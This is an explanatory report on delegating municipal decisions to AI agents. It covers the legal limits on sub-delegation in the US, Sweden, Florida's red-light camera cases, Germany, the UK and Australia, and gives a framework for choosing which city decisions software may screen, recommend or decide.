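# Delegating municipal decisions to AI agents: scope, escalation and accountability

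## How a city decides, and what an AI agent can do in it

Delegating municipal decisions to AI agents means letting software carry out some of the steps, and occasionally the last one, in city officials' decisions about matters such as building permits, calls for help and spending. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and accounts that let it carry out steps as well as answer questions. Delegation means that a body with legal power lets someone or something else use part of that power while staying responsible for it. Cities have always delegated because no council could read every application itself, but until recently they delegated to people. The agents now in city government mostly screen and advise, and seldom decide.

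### From the council to the permit counter

An American city gets its powers from its state, through statutes and usually a charter. The elected council holds most of these powers. It passes ordinances, which are local laws, and adopts the budget. Some matters go instead to a committee or an appointed board, such as a planning commission, which hears requests to use land in ways the zoning rules do not plainly allow. In many cities the council hires a professional manager to run the administration, and in others an elected mayor does that job. The manager or mayor appoints department heads, who divide the work among their staff. Authority over construction commonly passes to a building official, whose deputies review plans and sign permits.

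A plan reviewer who signs a permit for a deck is using a power delegated to her through several levels of authority, and a resident who objects can appeal up through the same levels. An AI agent at the permit counter would add one more level at the bottom. The city would first need to settle whether the law allows it to delegate to software, which depends on the state and the decision.

A city makes general rules and decides individual cases, and US law treats the two differently. A ban on back-yard fences above six feet is a general rule, while deciding whether the fence at a particular address is too high is a case. The budget belongs with the rules because it divides a year's money among departments and programs without ruling on anybody's application. In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that Denver owed a hearing to landowners it had charged for paving their street. In 1915 the Court held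 that nobody was owed an individual hearing when the state raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent. People who dislike a general measure can vote against the politicians behind it, but voting is little help to someone with a grievance about one fence.

### Ministerial and discretionary decisions

The law leaves officials more choice in some decisions than in others. In a ministerial decision, the official applies fixed rules to the facts and has no room for judgment. A permit to replace a water heater is a typical example. If the installer holds a license, the applicant has paid the fee and the unit meets the code, the official has to issue the permit.

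In a discretionary decision, the official uses judgment to choose among options the law allows. For example, a bar that wants to stay open until two in the morning beside a row of houses will often need a special permit, and the planning commission has to decide whether the bar is compatible with the neighborhood. Two careful commissions could hear the same evidence and reach different decisions without either breaking the law.

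Many applications require both ministerial and discretionary decisions. A fence in a historic district has a maximum height, but it may also have to suit the character of the street, which is a matter of judgment. Ministerial work can be difficult too, because someone still has to find the height on a hand-drawn plan or work out which side of a corner lot is the front yard. A ministerial decision can go wrong only through a mistake about the facts or about which rule applies, and software that reads drawings can make both kinds of mistake.

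A hypothetical city permit desk, with invented figures, illustrates the scale. It receives 6,000 applications a year for minor residential work such as fences, decks and water heaters. A staff review takes 40 minutes and costs the city $40. A wrong approval costs $2,000 on average, as much as fifty reviews. Reviewing every application takes 4,000 hours a year, which is work for two or three full-time people, and costs $240,000.

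### What an agent is made of

Suppose the hypothetical desk gives its fence applications to an agent. Dulko's January 2026 briefing for the American Planning Association, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, lists the parts of an agent as a language model, instructions, memory and tools. A government office must also consider the agent's credentials and a record of its actions.

The model reads the application and chooses the next step. By itself it can only produce text. It cannot open the city's parcel map or change a field in the permit system. City staff or a vendor write the instructions, which set out the task, the rules on fences, and when the agent must stop and pass the case to a person. Tools are ordinary software that the model can call, for example to look up a parcel or send an email. Memory is whatever the agent keeps from one step, or one case, to the next.

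Credentials are the accounts and permissions the tools run under. An agent with a reviewer's login can do whatever the reviewer can, but one with read-only access to the permit system cannot issue a permit there, even if it misreads its instructions. The record of actions lists each step with its time, input and result. Staff who want to know in October why a nine-foot fence was approved in June will have little other evidence.

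These parts work in a loop. The model requests the parcel record, and the surrounding software runs the lookup and returns the result. The record shows a corner lot, so the model requests the zoning map, and so on until it reaches an answer or a point where it has to stop. No one scripts this sequence in advance. Dulko describes the same cycle of perceiving, reasoning and acting for an agent that manages traffic signals. The agent changes the length of a green light, monitors the queues, and then keeps or reverses the change.

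The instructions need more care than their plain English suggests, because each one can in effect create a small general rule. For example, if the ordinance doesn't specify whether a retaining wall counts toward the height of the fence on top of it, and a staff member tells the agent to count it, the agent will do so for every such fence in the city.

A fixed-rule program, such as an online form that checks five answers against five criteria, follows steps a programmer set in advance, so the same answers always produce the same result. It cannot handle anything that does not fit its fields, such as a sketch of a yard. An agent can read the sketch, but it may interpret two similar sketches differently.

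A chatbot may use a language model, but it only produces text. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the city's annual list of such software, includes the MyCity chatbot, which answered questions about permits and licenses until the city shut it down in February 2026. A chatbot's wrong answer does harm when a resident relies on it, while an agent's wrong step may already be in the city's records before anyone has read it.

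Some products fall between these types. New York's public schools run a chatbot called Eureka! on their IT help desk. It follows scripts, as a fixed-rule program does, but it can also complete requests such as password resets. It finishes about 30 percent of its voice calls without a human.

Definitions of "agent" vary. NASCIO's *Beyond Generation* (2026), from the association of state chief information officers, reserves "agentic" for planning and "multi-step execution without human intervention". The Urban Institute's *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* requires only that humans be less directly involved than with traditional AI tools. Dulko counts adaptive traffic signals in Maricopa County, Arizona, as agents, although a signal controller need not contain a language model. Comparing counts of government agents therefore requires checking which definition each is based on.

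### Four degrees of use

The same agent can have a great deal of power or almost none, depending on when a person gets involved. At the lowest of four levels, the agent prepares a file. At the second it recommends an outcome, at the third it decides subject to a person's approval, and at the fourth it decides alone. New York's technology office now asks agencies to place each of their tools on the office's own scale, whose levels match these fairly well.

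| Degree of use | What the agent does with a fence application | What a person does | Nearest New York level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing a file | Checks that the application is complete, pulls the parcel record, notes the height on the drawing | Reads the file and decides | Informative |
| Recommending | Adds "approve" or "refuse" and cites the rule | Decides, and may ignore the advice | Informative |
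| Deciding subject to approval | Completes the permit and holds it | Releases or rejects each permit | Supervised |
| Deciding alone | Issues the permit | Nothing beforehand; may reverse it later | Monitored, or fully autonomous |

New York's "monitored" level covers tools that act unless an employee overrides them. At a permit desk, such a tool would issue the permit, and an employee could revoke it afterwards. This is closer to the tool deciding alone than to an employee approving its decision, because nobody has to review the decision before it takes effect.

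One agent can also have different degrees of autonomy for different decisions. The invented desk might let it issue water-heater permits on its own, but have it only prepare the file when a refusal looks likely.

The distinction between advising and deciding is hard to maintain in practice. With 6,000 applications a year, the invented desk receives about 24 each working day. A reviewer who rushes through all 24 first thing in the morning has left the decision to the agent, even if her name is on every permit. A survey of local government employees, reported by ICMA, the association of city and county managers, gives some reason to worry about this, since 28 percent said that AI results were rarely or never reviewed. The figure covers AI output in general, much of which may be routine drafting, so it is only a hint of how staff would treat an agent's recommendations on permits.

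### How far cities have gone

Nobody appears to have counted the AI agents that decide city cases on their own. The most detailed public evidence comes from New York. Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) notes that it is one of only a few cities that publish exactly which algorithms their agencies use. The city's Local Law 35 requires agencies to report every year on tools that use machine learning or similar methods to make or support decisions that materially affect the public. Agencies listed 86 tools at 19 agencies for 2025, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022.

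That is fast growth, but the list covers many kinds of tools. The public health laboratory uses 13 of the 86 to analyze genetic sequences, and many others edit pictures or write captions. The figures on autonomy, which the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation first collected for 2025, are more informative than the total. By the agencies' own labels, 40 tools only inform staff, 23 need an employee's permission to act, 11 act unless an employee overrides them, and 12 act with no employee involved.

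None of the twelve fully autonomous tools decides a person's case. Five caption or transcribe meetings and broadcasts, and two translate web pages. The others are two chatbots, an algebra tutor, a flood detector and a feature that shows students their chances of getting into a given high school.

Two tools at the "monitored" level come closer. One matches students to school places by a published procedure that works down each family's list of choices. The other scores households that ask for help under Homebase, a program to prevent homelessness. Applicants earn points for their answers to screening questions, and those above a threshold qualify for fuller services such as financial assistance. Workers may override a limited number of results with a supervisor's permission. Both tools matter a great deal to the families, and both apply a set formula without a language model. No entry on the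 list describes an AI agent. The Department of Buildings, which issues the city's construction permits, reported no tools. The appendix includes a made-up example of full autonomy, a chatbot that approves permit applications without staff review.

The list has gaps. Agencies certify their own reports, and the technology office has no means of verifying all of them, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024), a summary of a council hearing. The city's definition also excludes online forms that apply criteria set in advance. A simple program that granted or refused a benefit on its own could therefore be missing, although the list includes Photoshop three times, counting the Adobe suites that contain it.

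There is less evidence from outside New York. Dulko judges most current agentic deployments to be "experimental or narrowly scoped". Her examples include assistants on the non-emergency 311 lines in Phoenix and in Montgomery County, Maryland, which route requests to departments, and California plan-checking tools that flag problems before or alongside human review. Eight states told NASCIO that they had some agentic tools in production, but that doesn't show what cities are doing or who makes the final decisions. The American Planning Association's *Public-Sector AI Use* describes many agencies as stuck in small pilots because they lack the money to expand them. Even *The Agentic City*, an enthusiastic blueprint from Harvard's Data-Smart City Solutions, has agents guide residents through permits and route their requests while public employees keep their jobs.

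Smaller places are further behind. In survey results published by the University of Maryland, 5.4 percent of local governments called AI a high priority in spring 2024, and about two-thirds gave it low priority or none. The newest survey, reported on December 2 in WisBusiness' *Local government leaders report limited AI usage* (2026), went to 579 Wisconsin cities and villages, and 92 replied. About 65 percent of respondents used AI at least occasionally. Of those users, 58 percent kept to internal help such as drafting emails, 13 percent had public-facing tools such as chatbots, and 2 percent applied AI to large and complex problems. The published results do not separate agents from other AI, and the percentages are rough because so few places replied.

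Silva, Schwanke and Ruff (2026), in *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did*, found much the same among 35 respondents from mostly small Pennsylvania governments, who used AI mainly for writing, summarizing and taking notes. Half named a lack of staff expertise as the biggest barrier to responsible use, while 38 percent named budgets. Most had no policy on generative AI, and more than a quarter were using free personal accounts for city work.

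## Checking whether the law lets software make the decision

When the law gives a public body a power, that body must use the power itself unless the law also lets it delegate. Lawyers call this the rule against sub-delegation. It protects the legislature's choice of decision-maker. A state that gives a planning commission authority over late-night bars presumably wants the commissioners' judgment, which it would not get if they could hand the decision to anyone they liked.

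The rule covers the decision, not all the work around it. A commission can have staff assemble the file and a contractor mail the result. A city attorney reviewing an AI agent therefore has to work out which step is legally the decision, and then whether anyone other than the named official may make it. An agent that only prepares files will seldom raise legal problems, but one that issues permits on its own needs a clear legal basis. Recommendations are harder to classify. If the official who signs no longer decides anything, a court may find that the recommendation was the real decision. A Florida city lost a case over roughly this issue.

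Mistakes at this step are expensive because they can expose every decision the agent made to legal challenge. Suppose the hypothetical permit desk let an agent issue 3,000 of its 6,000 permits in a year (all figures are invented), and a court then held that the city had no power to delegate to software. All 3,000 permits would be open to challenge, including those any reviewer would have granted. Having staff review them at $40 each would cost $120,000, half of what the desk would have spent on staff review of every application from the start.

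### Sweden's change to its Local Government Act

Swedish councils leave most individual cases to committees of politicians, such as those for social services and building. The committees delegate routine cases to staff. Trelleborg, a municipality on the south coast, became the best-known test of whether software could make these decisions instead of staff. From 2017 it used a fixed-rule program on applications for social assistance, the means-tested payment of last resort. The program compared each application with public registers and could settle it without a caseworker.

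The disputes that followed were largely about secrecy. In 2018, the chief economist of Akademikerförbundet SSR, a union that represents social workers, complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsman after trying to find out how the program reached its decisions. A journalist, Freddi Ramel, asked for the source code and was refused. An administrative court of appeal then held that the code was a public document.

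There was also the plainer problem of whether the committee could give the program this power at all. *Val och beslut i kommuner och regioner* (Regeringen, 2022), the Swedish government's bill to change the old law, explains that a committee could delegate to its presiding members, a subcommittee, a single member, a substitute or an employee. That list did not include programs. Municipalities could automate every step leading up to a decision, but a person on the list had to make the decision itself. State agencies did not face this restriction and already made automated decisions in several fields, with results that the government considered mostly good.

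The amendment, in force since 1 July 2022, added an "automated decision function" to the list of those to whom a committee may delegate decisions in a particular case or group of cases. The enacted text of chapter 6, section 37, in Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i kommunallagen (2017:725)* (2022), matches the bill on this point. The government chose this over a separate procedure for machine decisions so that the existing delegation rules would apply. The committee remains responsible, as it does for an employee's decisions, and can take back a single case before the decision or withdraw the whole delegation at any time.

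The bill defines the function as anything identifiable that lets a machine make decisions without an official taking an active part in the individual case, whether it is a separate program or a feature of a case-management system. An AI agent that issued permits on its own would seem to fit this definition. Such an agent could still be unlawful in Sweden, because the amendment removed only one obstacle and several others remain.

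### Which Swedish decisions stay with people

Some decisions are off limits to any delegate, human or not. Section 38 keeps for the committee the goals and scope of its work, and any exercise of public power over an individual that raises a question of principle or is otherwise of major importance. A second list in the same section applies only to software. A committee may not delegate to an automated function:

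- cases where the only challenge is a "legality review", in which a court can strike down an unlawful decision but cannot replace it with a better one
- cases where the law allows no appeal
- procurement
- cases about "choice systems", under which residents pick among approved providers of services such as home care

Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i kommunallagen (2017:725)* (2023), in force since 1 January 2024, extended the last item to include authorisation systems, another way of admitting providers.

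These exclusions depend more on appeal rights than on how difficult the decisions are. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, but a country may permit them by statute if it provides suitable safeguards. The Swedish government reasoned that the country's Administrative Procedure Act supplies those safeguards, including access to the file, correction of errors and a full appeal. Where the Act does not fully apply, as in procurement, the government was not sure that the safeguards existed and did not let software make the decisions. It also excluded the choice systems for electronic identification, where the Act does apply, only to keep the rule uniform.

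Residential parking decisions are among the most routine a municipality makes, but software may not make them because the law allows no appeal. Some welfare decisions can qualify, even though far more is at stake for the resident. A US city has no reason to copy the list, but it can apply the same underlying test, which is whether a resident can reach someone with the power to correct the agent's mistake.

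Other statutes also limit which decisions software can make. When a law gives a decision to a named office-holder, such as a school principal, it isn't the committee's to delegate. Some welfare laws set investigation requirements that presuppose a human investigator. A decision that noticeably affects someone generally needs case-specific reasons, and software that can't produce them can't lawfully make the decision. The government suggested starting with permits and applications where clear rules determine the outcome and the applicant has supplied all the facts. It expected most systems to approve the straightforward cases and pass the rest to staff, as state agencies' systems commonly do.

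Regeringen declined to draw an exact line in advance and left that to the authorities and courts that apply the law. The Parliamentary Ombudsman supported the change but warned that it would be hard to decide which types of case were suitable. The committee must analyze the law and the risks before it delegates, then monitor the system in use. Sundsvalls kommun (2022), a municipality in the north, was preparing before the amendment took effect, with lawyers, technical staff and the departments concerned writing common guidelines. It planned to start with cases governed by clear rules, and school transport was an early candidate.

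### Should the council have to agree?

The strongest objection to the Swedish bill concerned who should decide whether to delegate decisions to software. A research center on municipal strategy at Linköping University argued that this differs in kind from delegating to an employee, so the choice should belong to the elected council and not the municipal committee. The conservative Moderate Party took up the point in parliament. Its members' dissent, printed in Konstitutionsutskottet's *Val och beslut i kommuner och regioner*, the constitutional committee's report on the bill, welcomed automation but called for the council's consent first. They argued that this would make it easier to hold someone to account and give the decisions more legitimacy. They had a precedent in the rule that committee members may attend meetings remotely only if the council has allowed it, which is surely a smaller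 step than handing decisions to software.

The government replied that since the Local Government Act of 1991, committees had not needed the council's permission to delegate, and that a single system was simpler to apply. Councils could still influence the matter through guidelines and the budget. Some municipalities preferred this, since they knew the procedure well. The majority in Konstitutionsutskottet agreed with the government. It also rejected the Moderates' other requests, that the source code be public and that residents be told when a machine has decided their case.

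The government's answer is convincing for a small program that checks the distance between a pupil's home and school. It is weaker for an AI agent, because a change to the agent's instructions might extend it to another type of case without any politician voting on it. The Swedish Act lets a council set guidelines for such an agent but does not require them. An American city that has to amend its code anyway could easily require a council vote on the first delegation of each kind. Finland has since passed its own general law on automated decisions (Finlands riksdag, *Riksdagens svar RSv 303/2022 rd*).

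### Florida's red-light cameras

American courts have said little about delegating decisions to AI agents, but Florida's courts spent four years on a similar question. In 2010 the state authorized cities to enforce red lights with cameras. Under the statute, a traffic enforcement officer issues the ticket, but an "agent" of the city may first carry out a "review" of the images. Many cities hired American Traffic Solutions, a private company, which ran the cameras and sorted the images. Motorists argued that the company was doing the officers' job.

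The city of Hollywood, Florida, lost the first big case, *City of Hollywood v. Eric Arem* (2014), which concerned a red-light camera ticket. Under the city's contract, a company first decided whether each image met the legal requirements and sent only those that did to an officer, who clicked a button marked "Accept". The company's system then printed and mailed a notice. If the owner did not respond, the system produced a ticket that the officer never saw, with her computer-generated signature. Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal held that the city had improperly delegated its police power. It said the company used "unfettered discretion" to choose which images the officer saw, and that she "merely acquiesces" in its decision. The court treated the ticket as void from the start and upheld its dismissal, although the camera had recorded the car failing to obey the signal.

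Aventura, a city a few miles to the south, used the same company. Its 2008 contract had almost the same clause as Hollywood's, but in July 2010, just after the state law took effect, the city replaced the clause with a narrower one. The company could now decide only whether to forward an image, and only the police could decide whether to issue a ticket. The city also gave the company written rules. The company had offered four possible lines to mark the edge of the intersection, including the crosswalk and the extension of the curb, and the city chose the painted stop line. The city also instructed the company to forward a right turn on red if the car had not stopped and was traveling at more than 15 miles an hour.

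Each month the company sent about 5,000 images to the police and held back about 3,000. It forwarded anything doubtful, anything the rules did not cover, and all images in certain categories, such as emergency vehicles. Its staff learned the phrase "when in doubt, send it out". The company recorded a reason for each image it held back, and a police sergeant occasionally reviewed these reports. Officers approved between 65 and 70 percent of the images they reviewed. At that rate, they would have issued roughly 3,250 to 3,500 tickets in a typical month and rejected at least 1,500 of the images the company sent.

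Luis Torres Jimenez turned right on red where a sign forbade it, then relied on the Hollywood ruling to challenge his ticket. He won in county court but lost on appeal. In *State Ex Rel. City of Aventura v. Jimenez* (2016), Florida's Third District Court of Appeal accepted the principle behind the Hollywood decision but found that the facts differed. The contract, written rules and actual practice left the company with essentially ministerial work. Close calls went to the police, and an officer decided whether there was probable cause (reasonable grounds to believe the driver had broken the law). The officer also gave the images a full professional review, and the rejection rate was good evidence of this. The court did not object to the automatic printing and mailing that followed, because that stage required no judgment.

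The Florida Supreme Court upheld this result in *Jimenez v. State* in 2018, but on a narrower question. Jimenez had dropped the argument about unlawful delegation. He now argued that "review" in the statute meant only checking that an image was complete and usable, and that cities with their own sorting rules broke the state's requirement of uniform traffic law. The court rejected both arguments. Under the main opinion, the statute lets an agent review images for any purpose short of determining probable cause. The court approved the Aventura decision and *City of Oldsmar v. Trinh*, a 2016 ruling in which another appeal court had disagreed with the Hollywood judges. It disapproved the Hollywood decision to the extent that it was inconsistent with its own ruling. The court did not decide how much judgment a city may delegate when no statute allows for review by an agent.

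The justices also split over how much the written rules mattered. Only three of the seven joined the main opinion, whose holding refers to review "in accordance with written guidelines" from the city. Three others signed a concurrence by Justice Charles Canady, quoted in WUSF's *Red-Light Cameras Here To Stay, Florida Supreme Court Rules* (2018). Canady thought a city could have a company screen images "in any way the local government sees fit", provided that only officers issued tickets. The seventh justice agreed only with the result. A cautious city would write the rules, because they take little effort and satisfy both groups of justices. The Florida Statutes' *Mark Wandall Traffic Safety Program* (2025) still contains the provision that lets officers issue these tickets.

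For a city considering an AI agent, Aventura's arrangement is a workable model for software that screens and recommends. It doesn't support letting software decide alone, because every judge in these cases took for granted that an officer had to issue the ticket. Aventura's screening errors were also easier to accept than they would be in most permit work, because when the company wrongly set an image aside, a guilty driver escaped a fine and had no reason to complain. If an agent wrongly set aside permit applications as hopeless and no one reviewed them, the applicants would be harmed, and a court might well be less tolerant of that.

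### Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia

Section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means on two conditions. Another legal provision must permit it for that kind of case, and the law must leave the authority neither discretion nor any margin of judgment in applying a legal term. The second condition is close to the distinction between ministerial and discretionary decisions. German cities mostly work under their own state's procedure act, so they have to check that text too. The German rule gives officials more certainty than Sweden's approach but less room, because a German authority has to find, or wait for, a law that covers a new type of case, while a Swedish committee can delegate it by its own vote.

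The United Kingdom has no such rule for councils. Section 101 of the Local Government Act 1972, which covers England and Wales, lets a council arrange for a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another local authority to carry out its functions. The list does not include software, much as was the case in Sweden before 2022.

A council could argue that software is a tool, like a calculator, rather than a delegate, and that the officer who sets it up has decided all the cases in advance. That argument suits a fixed-rule program better than an AI agent, because the officer cannot know beforehand how an agent will read a particular drawing. A court could also ask why section 101 has nothing like section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, where Parliament expressly allowed a computer to make certain benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation.

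The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the data protection limits on automated decisions, but permission to process someone's data this way does not give a council the power to delegate the decision to software. In September 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, included automated decision-making by public bodies in its new program of work. Until that work leads to reform, the safest course for an English council is to have an officer make the decision and use the agent to prepare it.

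In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Australia's Federal Court considered whether the tax office had made a decision at all. A taxpayer had received a letter from the office that appeared to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 in full settlement of his debt, including interest. He paid it, and the office then demanded the interest. An officer had produced the letter by entering details into a computer template, and the office argued that nobody had decided to waive the interest.

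Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They thought a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and here there was only the letter. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with the way governments now work, and that it would be unfair to let an authority disown what its own systems had sent out.

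The ruling may not apply widely, because it concerned a badly worded form letter rather than a system set up to decide cases. But the majority's test is a problem for any city whose agent decides alone. A resident could build a deck relying on an agent's approval, and the city could later say that no decision existed. Some Australian statutes, including the social security legislation, avoid this by treating a computer's decision as the decision of the responsible official. A city could put a similar sentence in its own ordinance if state law allows it.

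### When a company supplies the agent

Most cities will buy their agents, and US law separately limits giving public power to private parties. The concern is that a private party has its own interests and doesn't answer to voters. In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928), the US Supreme Court struck down a Seattle rule that allowed a home for the elderly poor in a residential district only if the owners of two-thirds of the nearby property consented. The neighbors could refuse out of selfishness or on a whim, and no official could overrule them. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a federal law that let the larger coal producers help set wages and hours for their competitors.

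Courts have allowed private parties to help with government decisions when the government keeps the final say. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (June 2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy fund for which a private nonprofit company prepares the financial projections. The company only advises the Federal Communications Commission, which can revise its figures before they determine what telephone carriers pay. That case concerned a federal agency, but state courts apply their own tests to cities, and some are stricter. The Texas Supreme Court set out eight factors in 1997, including whether the private party has a financial interest that conflicts with its public role and whether officials can meaningfully review what it does.

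Florida's Third District Court of Appeal said that under state law, a government may use private companies if it keeps the essential decisions, or controls them through standards that deny the company unfettered discretion. The court cited a county that had lawfully hired a private firm to collect debts from code violations. It also cited a utility commission that let its staff approve a rate increase, since the commission had set the conditions and the staff only checked that the utility met them.

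An AI agent makes the second half of that test harder to meet. A debt collector's instructions stay the same until somebody changes them, but a vendor that updates the language model behind a permit agent could change how the agent reads a drawing even if the city's written rules stay the same. If the vendor can also edit the agent's instructions, it may in practice be deciding what the ordinance means. The Florida judges did not have to consider either possibility, because Aventura had chosen the rules and the company's employees looked for simple things such as a red light and a painted line. A contract that gives the city control over instructions and model changes would strengthen the city's position.

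### Questions for the city attorney

Sundsvall turned its guidelines into a list of questions for staff to work through before automating a type of decision. The first question in its *Checklista för bedömning av automatiserat beslutsfattande* is whether the Local Government Act forbids the delegation. An American version has to establish first where the power comes from, which may be a state statute, a charter or an ordinance, and is often a mixture.

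1. Which law creates the power to make this decision, and whom does it name? If it names one official, may that official delegate, and to whom? The International Building Code, a model that most US jurisdictions adopt in some form, lets the building official give powers to deputies and other employees, and an agent is neither.
2. At what exact step does the decision take legal effect? For a permit this may be the signature, the entry in the permit system or the notice to the applicant. The agent's credentials should stop short of that step unless the answers to the other questions allow it to go further.
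3. Does any state or local law already permit automated decisions of this kind? If not, can the council authorize them by ordinance, or does the state legislature have to act? Aventura had an explicit state law behind it, and many cities will not.
4. Does the rule call for judgment anywhere, including in words such as "adequate" or "compatible"? If it does, who will set the standard the agent applies, and does that person have the authority to make rules?
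5. If a company supplies the agent, can it change the outcome of cases without the city's approval?
6. Can a resident appeal to a person who is able to replace the decision, and does the process meet the constitutional requirement of due process?
7. If a person signs each decision, what records would persuade a judge that the signature was more than a formality? Aventura could point to the 30 to 35 percent of images its officers rejected.
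8. If a court finds the delegation invalid, what happens to the decisions already made, and can the council or the proper official ratify them?

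## Choosing which decisions to hand over

A city may be unwise to let an AI agent make a decision even when the law allows it. Sweden's exclusions, for example, don't cover some welfare decisions that few cities would want to hand over first. Once the attorney has ruled out what the law forbids, the department needs a list to choose among the remaining decisions.

A practical way to list the decisions is to collect everything the department issues that changes someone's position, such as permits, refusals, fines and refunds. Each kind gets a row showing the rule behind it, who signs it, how many the department issued last year, how long each took and how many people challenged the result. Some rows then need splitting. Allowing a fence on an ordinary lot is a different decision from allowing one in a historic district, even if the application form is the same. Approvals and refusals also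 belong in separate rows, because mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals hurt different people.

### Six questions to ask about each decision

1. Do rules settle the case? A cheap test is to have two reviewers decide the same twenty old files separately. If they often disagree about the outcome, and not just about a measurement, the decision involves judgment.
2. Can the agent verify the facts? This is easiest when they are in the city's own records, like a lot line or a payment date. A resident's account of why she missed a deadline is much harder to check.
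3. Can the city undo the act? Reversing a credit on an account takes a minute. A building permit is easy to revoke until someone pours concrete.
4. Whom would an error hurt? It might be the applicant, the city's own budget, or a neighbor who had no part in the case.
5. Would anyone notice the error? People complain about wrong refusals, but hardly anyone reports a permit she should not have received. The city will find most of those errors only if staff recheck cases.
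6. Is the volume large enough to matter? Testing and supervising an agent can cost nearly as much for forty cases a year as for four thousand.

Case volume comes last because it measures only what the city could save. If an error would do serious harm that the city cannot undo, the agent should not decide alone, no matter how many cases there are.

### Five decisions in the invented city

Suppose staff time costs $1 a minute across the whole city, the same rate as at the hypothetical permit desk. All the case numbers, times and costs here are invented, including a $15 late fee on water bills.

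| | Fence permit | Zoning variance | Parking-fine waiver | Shelter placement | Late-fee refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do rules settle it? | Yes, outside historic districts | No, a board weighs hardship | Partly; the test is "good cause" | No, staff weigh need and safety | Yes, if the payment arrived on time |
| Can the agent verify the facts? | Mostly, though drawings can mislead | Partly | A broken meter, yes; an illness, seldom | Seldom on the same night | Yes, from payment records |
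| Can the city undo it? | Cheaply until the fence goes up | Hardly, after construction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whom would an error hurt? | Owner and neighbors | Owner and neighbors | Driver or city, slightly | Person seeking a bed, other shelter residents | Customer or city, by $15 |
| Would anyone notice? | Often a neighbor would | Probably, after a public hearing | Wrong refusals only | Often not | Wrong refusals only |
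| Yearly volume and staff cost | 1,500 at 40 minutes: $60,000 | 40 at 10 hours: $24,000 | 3,000 at 15 minutes: $45,000 | 2,000 at 45 minutes: $90,000 | 4,000 at 10 minutes: $40,000 |
| Sensible first use of an agent | Approve plain cases, pass the rest to staff | Prepare the file | Grant waivers for recorded meter faults, pass the rest to staff | List open beds for staff | Decide alone, with rechecks |

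Errors in shelter placement do the most harm and are the hardest to repair. Someone the agent wrongly turns away may spend the night outdoors and never file a complaint. But shelter placement also has the highest staff costs, so a manager who ranked decisions by savings would hand it over first.

The late-fee refund is the easiest decision to hand over. Reviewing a request for a $15 refund takes $10 of staff time, and the answer depends on two dates in the billing system. It hardly needs an AI agent, since a fixed-rule program can compare the dates and a language model would help only with reading residents' emails. The city could also grant every request without checking. On these invented figures, that would cost less than reviewing them all if more than a third were valid, but the saving could disappear if residents found out and sent more invalid requests.

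Letting the agent approve fences is riskier than letting it approve refunds, and would save about the same amount. If the agent approved 1,000 plain fences a year, the city would save up to $40,000 in review time, as much as it now spends on reviewing refunds. But 20 more wrong approvals than staff would have made, at a hypothetical cost of $2,000 each, would cancel those savings.

### When applying a fixed rule is unlawful

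The parking waiver shows how automating a decision can break the law. Suppose the ordinance lets an official waive a fine for good cause, and someone instructs the agent to refuse every request that arrives after 30 days. The rule is easy to automate, but the city is no longer exercising the judgment the council asked for. Courts in England and other common-law countries call this fettering discretion. It is unlawful, and a court can set the decision aside.

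In 1981 the English Court of Appeal ruled against the London borough of Wandsworth on this ground. The council had resolved not to use its child-welfare powers to help house families who had made themselves homeless intentionally. The court held that the council had to consider each child's needs.

Authorities may still follow a settled policy if they remain willing to listen to an applicant with something new to say. In *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1971), a government department refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal on that basis.

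American lawyers seldom use the term, but US courts also overturn decisions by officials who failed to use the discretion they had. The courts do, however, let agencies settle some recurring questions by general rule. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court let the federal government use published tables to determine whether jobs existed for people claiming disability benefits, although each claimant still had a hearing on her own abilities. A US city that wants a 30-day limit on waivers would do better to have the council adopt it than to put it in an agent's instructions.

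Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, thinks fettering is a manageable problem. Officials already bind themselves with internal guidelines, and Covilla would treat an algorithm that the responsible official has approved in much the same way. Covilla adds that machine-learning systems can update their models, much as people learn from experience. But a later update does little for a resident whose case is unusual today, and a language model does not normally learn from the cases it handles.

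Unlike a fixed-rule program, an agent can read a letter explaining why the usual rule should not apply. If its instructions send every such letter to an official with power to depart from the rule, the city has a good argument that it still considers exceptions. If the agent weighs the letter and refuses an exception on its own, the city would have to persuade a court that software can exercise the official's judgment.

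### Should software exercise judgment at all?

Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Assessing Automated Administration* that a machine needs only to do better than the officials who make these decisions now, not be perfect. People get tired, favor evidence that fits what they already believe, and treat similar cases differently. Judges' criminal sentences vary with the defendant's race, and results in disability claims differ markedly from one official to another. Coglianese and Lai cite research suggesting that algorithms could cut jailing before trial by up to 42 percent with no increase in crime, or help inspectors identify as many as 600 percent more water-pollution violators.

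Both findings concern predictions that somebody can check later, as when an inspector visits a factory and either finds a violation or doesn't. No comparable check shows whether a zoning board was right to grant a variance, so a city would struggle to tell whether an agent had done better than the board.

Coglianese and Lai's own preconditions also exclude many discretionary decisions. An agency needs enough money and expertise, a precisely defined goal, and plenty of relevant data that fit the people the system will affect. They had in mind algorithms that learn from past cases. A language-model agent can run on a vague instruction and no local data, so a city can more easily skip these conditions. But the city still needs a clear goal and a good set of past cases to test whether the agent works.

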